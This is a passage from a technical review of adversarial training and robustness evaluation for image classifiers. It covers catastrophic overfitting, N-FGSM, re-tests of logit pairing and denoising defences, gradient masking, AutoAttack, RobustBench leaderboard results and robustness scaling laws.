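de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented the collapse at the cost of plain FGSM training. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy copy:

x_noisy = x + η, with every ηᵢ drawn uniformly between −k and k

x_train = x_noisy + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_noisy, y))

The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε. The method does not clip the result to the box around x, so a pixel can move up to 3ε from its original value, although the test attacks stay within ε.

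De Jorge and colleagues leave out the clipping because it undoes part of the attack. If noise has already raised a pixel by ε and the gradient step would raise it further, clipping cancels the whole step for that pixel. This happens more often as the noise increases, and the training image comes to resemble one with random noise alone. Training on such images gives little protection except at small budgets. They treat the noise as a way of varying the training data and give the attack its full budget starting from the noisy image.

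Both changes were necessary. Without noise, training collapsed however large the gradient step was. With k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave a robust accuracy of 49.7% at 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. A larger step evidently needs more noise.

These results cast doubt on the idea that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. The typical change per pixel in N-FGSM is 1.53ε, larger than in plain FGSM, and the gradient step alone is as long as the one that leads to collapse without noise. de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss after training and found a smooth surface like the one GradAlign produces, which suggests that strong noise makes the loss more linear without an explicit penalty. The two findings are compatible if collapse depends on how well a linear approximation of the loss holds over the gradient step. Either taking a shorter step or training the network to have a more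 linear loss can improve that approximation.

N-FGSM also worked on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, random-start training collapsed on this network, though not on the smaller ResNet-18. N-FGSM kept 49.5% robust accuracy, compared with 52.6% for 10-step PGD training.

The results on ImageNet are less clear. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.1%, while random-start training kept 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the opposite at the same budget: random-start training collapsed to 0.1% after about three epochs, and plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. Neither team reports repeated runs on ImageNet, and their training procedures differed, for example in whether image size grew during training. At this budget, whether a run collapses may depend more on such details than on the random start. N-FGSM's 0.6-point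 lead is also weak evidence that it works better, because it used a learning-rate schedule that the team found by accident while debugging, though they report that the same schedule did not help the other two methods.

### Which explanations predict the collapse

Low gradient alignment is nearly the same thing as the failure, because if FGSM stops finding harmful changes that exist, the gradient must change direction somewhere in the box. In the CIFAR-10 run described above, alignment and PGD accuracy fell in the same epoch, so monitoring alignment would have given little warning. Keeping alignment high prevented the collapse, which is better evidence that alignment matters.

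Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on its strength, λ. At 16/255, some runs with a small λ still collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no collapse at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs, but de Jorge and colleagues found that the default λ of 0.2 failed under a different long schedule, and had to raise it to 0.632.

The doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* links the onset of the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, an idea its author first published in 2023. These are training images on which the attack lowers the loss it is meant to raise. The one-pixel example of a degenerate solution contains one, since FGSM lowers the loss from 0.1 to 0. According to the thesis, training on such images further distorts the boundary between classes, which makes the next attack lower the loss on more images.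 A small flaw can therefore grow quickly, which would explain why the collapse is so sudden.

In a random-start run at 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch, and abnormal examples were already present in the eighth. A penalty that suppresses these examples prevented the collapse. Of the explanations discussed here, this one comes closest to predicting the collapse, and monitoring the warning sign would take little extra computation because one-step training already computes the loss before and after the attack. But the presence of some abnormal examples an epoch earlier does not establish how many are too many, or how long before the collapse their number starts to rise.

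The shortcuts described in the same thesis and the backdoor described by Zhao and colleagues are two accounts of what a collapsed network has learned. Both fit the jump in accuracy under FGSM, but neither predicts when it will happen. The thesis also reports that changing the weights slightly during training disrupts the shortcuts and so prevents the collapse. This is some evidence that the shortcuts help cause the collapse, though changing the weights could also prevent it by making the loss more linear in general.

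Shorter steps, more noise, weight perturbation, and penalties on abnormal examples or on gradients that change direction have each prevented collapse in some setting. Because so many different remedies can work, the success of any one is weak evidence for the explanation that inspired it.

Pan's experiment with averaged weights, described earlier, instead concerns why the training loss doesn't reveal the collapse. The weight drift accompanies the collapse and makes it hard to see, but the experiment doesn't explain why the weights drift in that direction.

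Researchers also disagree over whether catastrophic overfitting is related to robust overfitting, the slower decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The thesis argues that both, along with ordinary overfitting, come from memorising particular training patterns too strongly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider them distinct, because longer training with GradAlign slightly reduced robustness on test images without any collapse. The separation is clearer with N-FGSM, which never collapsed over 200 epochs at 8/255, even though robust accuracy fell from a peak of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end. Preventing catastrophic overfitting evidently doesn't prevent robust overfitting, though the two may still share a cause.

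### One step against several at equal cost

De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with each method and tested every network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The number of passes per batch is based on the number of attack steps, except for GradAlign, where it is based on the measured slowdown.

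| Training | Passes per batch | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 2 | 66.1 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1 | 48.1 | 36.4 | 27.7 |
| 2-step PGD | 3 | 67.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 6 | 67.1 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| 10-step PGD | 11 | 68.3 | 51.3 | 39.9 | 32.2 |

N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign with a third of the compute. On CIFAR-10, the gap between N-FGSM and 10-step PGD training grows with the perturbation budget, from 1.2 points at 4/255 to 4.5 points at 16/255. The small gap doesn't hold on every dataset. On SVHN at 8/255, N-FGSM reaches 45.6% and 10-step PGD training reaches 54.0%. The paper reports that PGD training takes ten times as much compute as N-FGSM, but PGD training uses 11 passes and N-FGSM uses 2, which is a ratio of 5.5.

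Accepting lower clean accuracy can close part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. The N-FGSM setting that reached 49.7% at 8/255 had 77.3% clean accuracy, compared with 80.6% for the default setting and 80.7% for 10-step PGD training.

The better choice between one-step and PGD training depends on how much computation is available. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, 7-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and random-start FGSM training did slightly better in 12. One-step training is therefore the better choice for a short run at 8/255. It gains little from a longer run, since N-FGSM reached 48.1% in 30 epochs and its best network over 200 epochs reached 48.5%. PGD training gained more from extra time, reaching 50.7% in 69 minutes. Adding a second attack step takes one more pass per batch and gains 1.5 points over N-FGSM at 8/255, but at 16/255 it brings back the risk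 of collapse.

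## Defended classifiers re-tested with longer and stronger attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. Many early tests stopped after ten attack steps or fewer. When researchers repeated such tests with more steps, or with attacks that make better use of each step, measured accuracy fell by a few percentage points for some defences and to zero for others.

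### Two ImageNet defences under more steps

Kannan and colleagues got only 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet from training on a mix of clean and PGD images. They then added a penalty called adversarial logit pairing, which raised the reported figure to 27.9%. Writing f(x) for the network's list of logits, the training loss becomes

Loss = J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x_adv)‖²

where J is the usual loss on the mixed batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their reasoning was that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a clean image and its attacked copy have the same label, but not that one is a copy of the other. Training an Inception v3 this way took about six days on 53 graphics cards, and clean accuracy was 72%.

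Kannan and colleagues tested their network with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 (on a scale of 0 to 1), took at most 10 steps, and aimed for a random class or the least likely one. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) took the released network and raised the number of steps in the accompanying test code from 20 to 100, which reduced accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps towards random classes, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network choose the attacker's target class on 98.6% of the images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

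The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks, so they aren't a direct before-and-after comparison. The first is for an Inception v3 network, and the second is for the released network, which was a residual network. Kannan and colleagues' paper also reported 30.2% for a residual network, but they said that the paper's figures came from networks they hadn't released. They accepted the re-test's result for the released one. The re-test therefore shows that logit pairing can produce a network with almost no robustness, but not how the unreleased networks would have scored.

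Plots of the loss suggest why ten steps were too few. Around some images, the loss of the network trained with logit pairing was bumpier than that of an undefended one, and lower close to the image. Attacks still got through this region, but they needed more steps. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives the same explanation in its title.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ImageNet networks against a much longer attack with practically the same budget, 16 levels out of 256. The networks trained only on attacked images. Each attack took 30 one-level steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class, starting from a random point in 80% of the batches and from the clean image in the rest. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152 on 128 V100 graphics cards, or roughly 4,900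 and 6,700 card-hours.

They also built a version of the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks. For each position, a block averages the network's internal values over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones, and adds the result to the original values. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale throughout.

| Network | Tested by | Attacker's goal | Steps | Accuracy |
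|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, logit pairing | Kannan and colleagues | Random or least likely class, worst result | Up to 10 | 27.9 |
| Released residual network, logit pairing | Engstrom and colleagues | Random class | Up to 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Released residual network, logit pairing | Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong class | Up to 1,000 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-101, PGD training | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 10 | 49.7 |
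| ResNet-152, PGD training | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 10 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-152, PGD training | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 2,000 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152, PGD training and denoising | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 10 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-152, PGD training and denoising | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 100 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152, PGD training and denoising | Xie and colleagues | Random class | 2,000 | 42.6 |

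The denoising network's accuracy fell 10 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 100, and another 3 when it went from 100 to 2,000. Part of the first drop comes from how weak the 10-step attack was. Its steps of 1.6 levels add up to 16, but the box is 32 levels wide, so about half of the randomly initialized pixels could not have reached the edge they were moving toward, even if every step went the same way. The attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that it was near its limit, though a different attack might lower accuracy further.

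Xie and colleagues report only attacks with a randomly chosen target class, and making a classifier output one particular wrong class out of 999 is harder than making it output any wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. Accuracy under an untargeted attack would therefore probably be well below 42.6%.

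Even so, the contrast with logit pairing is large. A plain ResNet-101 with no denoising blocks kept 49.7% accuracy at a budget where Inception v3 had kept almost none in the failed 2016 attempt at iterative training, so ImageNet itself was evidently not the obstacle. Xie and colleagues changed the network, the number of steps, the start, the batches and the length of training together, so their results do not show which change mattered. The results do count against the suspicion that training on targeted attacks was what weakened logit pairing. Engstrom and colleagues had listed that choice as a departure from the standard objective, but Xie and colleagues made it too.

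The denoising blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy under attack by 3 points at both ends of the table. Blocks without the averaging helped less, although they had as many extra weights as several of the denoising versions. Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, which also reduced clean accuracy from 78.9% to 62.3% in the ResNet-152 without denoising blocks.

Xie and colleagues also re-tested the denoising defence that had won the NIPS 2017 competition. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five of that year's best attacks. The perturbation budget was 32, twice the competition's largest. The defence's accuracy was 0.04%, compared with 43.1% for their plain ResNet-152.

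### Why PGD can stall

Running PGD for 2,000 steps instead of ten does not always give a stronger attack, so adding steps is not enough to test a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons why PGD can stop improving long before it reaches the worst case.

One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. When PGD with momentum ran for 1,000 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the loss tended to level off below the best value found, whichever of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε it used. In the two-pixel example, a step of 1 makes the attack jump back and forth between the same two points forever. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

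The other is the cross-entropy loss. Let z₁, z₂, … be the logits and p₁, p₂, … the probabilities that the network computes from them. The gradient that PGD follows is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. For example, if three classes have logits 10, 8 and 4 and the first is correct, its probability is 0.88 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool. But the second class's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD's steps don't change the image.

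One published CIFAR-10 defence had a gradient of zero for almost every pixel value. It classified 81.3% of clean test images correctly, and 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein found that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. An attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

### Signs of a masked gradient

A network can mask its gradient through large logits or, as the ImageNet network showed, through one-step training. A tester cannot distinguish masking from robustness by high robust accuracy alone, but some patterns in the results reveal masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes two that appeared earlier in this report. In one, a one-step attack beats an iterative attack, and in the other, an attack's success rate drops as the budget grows.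 Neither would occur if the attacks found the worst case.

If transferred images or random guessing cause more errors than the network's own gradient, the gradient is misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated testing, runs this check before the main evaluation, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between the two kinds of attack. Another check raises the budget above half of the pixel range, which allows the attack to turn every image grey. If the network still seems accurate at that budget, it is only because the search failed to find images that fool it.

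A network can pass some of these checks and fail others. Mądry and colleagues' wide FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network lost more accuracy to PGD than to FGSM, as it should, but failed the test with transferred images. The released logit-pairing network needed a different test, in which steps are added to the attack until accuracy stops falling. Passing every check does not prove that a network is robust. According to Kannan and colleagues, PGD training was the only defence of its kind that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried and failed to break. Their failure was good evidence in 2018 because they had adapted their attacks to each defence by hand.

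### An attack that chooses its own step size

Adapting attacks by hand takes skill, and a defender testing their own method has little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, so their replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), has only one setting, the number of steps.

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole box.
2. Compute an ordinary step, z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL)), then mix in some of the previous movement: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).
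3. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η was left alone last time and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving η, go back to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

With 100 steps, the published rule places checkpoints, where the step size η may be halved, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the box of allowed perturbations, and the later intervals let it refine what it has found. For ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, η starts at 16 levels and falls to half a level after five halvings. A PGD attack that alternates between two points raises the loss on only half of its steps, so this rule would soon reduce its step size.

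To deal with saturation, Croce and Hein also designed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the correct class has logit 10 and the other two classes have logits 8 and 4, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this value unchanged because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. The loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which Mądry and colleagues used as a check, is also positive for misclassified images, but it has no denominator, so its size depends on the scale of the logits.

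The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Averaged over 43 defended networks, the best of the standard PGD settings left 54.8% accuracy with cross-entropy, and APGD left 54.0%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. On individual networks, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. The networks where PGD did better mostly had masked gradients, and large steps of 2ε happened to work best on them.

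### Four attacks in one test

Both versions of APGD rely on the network's gradient, so Croce and Hein combined them with two attacks that work differently and called the combination AutoAttack.

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss runs once, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes.
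- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It also runs for 100 steps on each of nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradient at all. It tries up to 5,000 random changes, sees only the network's output scores, and keeps the changes that help.

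An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four. One that does has withstood 1,900 gradient-guided steps and 5,000 random trials.

Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some defences. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.0% under APGD with DLR. Another had 58.1% under FAB but 0.5% under APGD with DLR. On a third, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, reduced it to 20.4%. Square Attack did better than the other attacks despite having less information, which is the sign of masking described above.

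### How far published accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. In nine further tests on defences that add randomness to the network, accuracy was lower every time, by up to 38 points. Where the randomness had much influence, they averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step.

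The table lists networks from this history and adversarial interpolation training, a 2019 method whose claimed robust accuracy of 68.7% was the highest among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255. Figures are in percent, and perturbation budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Dataset and ε | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
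| One-step, random start (Wong and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Free training (Shafahi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.1 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Local linearization (Qin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.3 | 68.7 | 36.5 |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 | 89.6 | 88.5 |
| One-step, random start (Wong and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 | 88.8 | 82.9 |

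When re-tested with AutoAttack, the method with the highest claimed accuracy under attack scored lower than PGD training from 2017, as did several others that had claimed a record. The re-test confirmed only the accuracy that Qin and colleagues had reported. They had tested their network with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 3 points from the 47.0% that Croce and Hein use for comparison, or by about 2 points from 45.8%, the lowest accuracy in the original paper. Either drop is small by the standards of the list.

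The results on this network support the conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst loss that any gradient method can find. Three gradient attacks with different losses and search rules left 44.8%, 44.3% and 44.8% of images correctly classified, and pooling them with Square Attack left 44.0%. If gradient methods could reach much higher loss peaks, one of these attacks should have found more of them. The conjecture does not hold for networks in general, because on some defences one gradient attack left most images correctly classified while another caused nearly all of them to be misclassified.

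On MNIST, both APGD attacks left Mądry and colleagues' network with 90.6% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses random search, left it with 88.6%. Random search did at least as well as any gradient attack on all nine MNIST networks in the study. This is consistent with the thresholding filters found in the PGD-trained network, which keep some harmful changes from showing up in the gradient. The result weakens the practical claim attached to the conjecture, that a network robust to PGD is safe from any attack people are likely to run, but it doesn't contradict the conjecture itself, which is about gradient methods.

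### The leading accuracies in 2026

AutoAttack became the entry test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. Because new defences might exploit weaknesses in one fixed test, *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, also invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular entries. The leaderboard ranks each classifier by the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for it.

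In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The record for robust accuracy had risen from 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 59.5% in 2019, when researchers added unlabelled real images to the training data, then to 65.9% in 2020 and 70.7% in 2023. The 2024 network still ranked first in mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first, and all 98 CIFAR-10 leaderboard networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) examines date from 2018 to 2024.

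The training method is much like the one from 2017 and differs mostly in scale. Every update uses a 10-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255, and the loss balances accuracy on clean and attacked images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million more with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, and used one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

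| CIFAR-10 network | Weights (millions) | Synthetic images (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | about 365 | 300 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 79 | 300 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 | 50 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The 365 million figure is an extrapolation from the sizes of the shallower networks of the same width. Training the largest network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network in the middle row is more robust than the one from 2023, with the same training computation and less than a third of the weights, so robustness depends on more than size.

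MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to a network that has already finished adversarial training. Applied to the leading network, it scored 75.3% under AutoAttack and briefly looked like an improvement. But gradients pass poorly through the added operation. When testers replaced it with a smooth approximation while computing the gradient, accuracy dropped to 73.1%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. RobustBench records the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. MeanSparse fell from 44.8% to 42.3% there, compared with 42.7% for the unmodified network. An older entry, which adds a differential-equation block to a robust network, lost 7 points of accuracy on adversarial images made against the network it was built on.

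Further attacks have barely lowered the robust accuracy of the top-ranked plainly trained networks. A newer attack named MALT lowered that of the best CIFAR-100 network by 0.01 percentage points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that another attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack on top-ranked networks. These results make it unlikely that the 73.7% network would collapse under a stronger attack as logit pairing did, though its accuracy could still fall by a fraction of a point.

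On ImageNet the usual budget is now 4/255, a quarter of what Kannan and Xie used, so newer results are not directly comparable with theirs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 74.7% on clean images for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights. Training ran for 300 passes through the data with strong image augmentation. The leaderboard also includes larger networks, so the best known result may be higher than 49.7%. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested one ImageNet network at this budget, and its accuracy under attack was 27.6% on 1,000 images.

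Some of that gain comes from the network's design. *EasyRobust* (2025) found that a small vision transformer beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack. The measured accuracy also depends on the attack. The ViT-B/16 kept 52.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, 2.5 points more than under AutoAttack.

### What more computation could buy

The leading CIFAR-10 network came out of an attempt to predict how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images each. They repeated this with image generators of different quality and fitted formulas to the results. For a given quality of data, the main one is

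L = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and L a loss that mixes clean and attacked performance. The constants A, B, p, q and E come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they get.

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of images, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. With good synthetic data, it is best to increase both at nearly the same rate, so four times the computation should go into about twice as many weights and twice as many images. With poor data, the fit favours larger networks over more images. By this estimate, the 2023 record-holder had too many weights for the amount of computation used to train it, which is how the WideResNet-82-8 could overtake it.

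The same formula predicts that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, several hundred million times as many as the 73.7% network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024.

The 90% figure is uncertain because it depends on a floor that the researchers built into the formula, following earlier work on language models. They also fitted a plain power law without a floor. For one of the better image generators, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the two fits with a floor put the lowest possible loss at 0.55 or 0.56 on the same data, however much computation is used. Nobody has trained anywhere near that scale, so the disagreement is unresolved. The finding that each further point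 of robustness takes far more computation is better supported, since networks trained at the recommended sizes did reach the expected robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a ceiling on robust accuracy. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to classify those attacked images. They got about 64% right on average. If they had got the other 7,371 right, people would score 90.5% on the whole attacked test set. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or the picture now seemed to show something other than its original label. With those images removed, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

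The match between 90.5% and the predicted plateau is suggestive at best, because the human figure comes from only three people on the same team, who also misclassified a fair number of the clean images. Judging by the reported gap between clean and attacked images, roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without any attack. The invalid images are harder to dismiss. On 32-by-32 pictures, a change of 8 levels per pixel, chosen to fool a very robust network, can sometimes alter what a person sees, and a classifier that gives the same answer as the person is then marked wrong.
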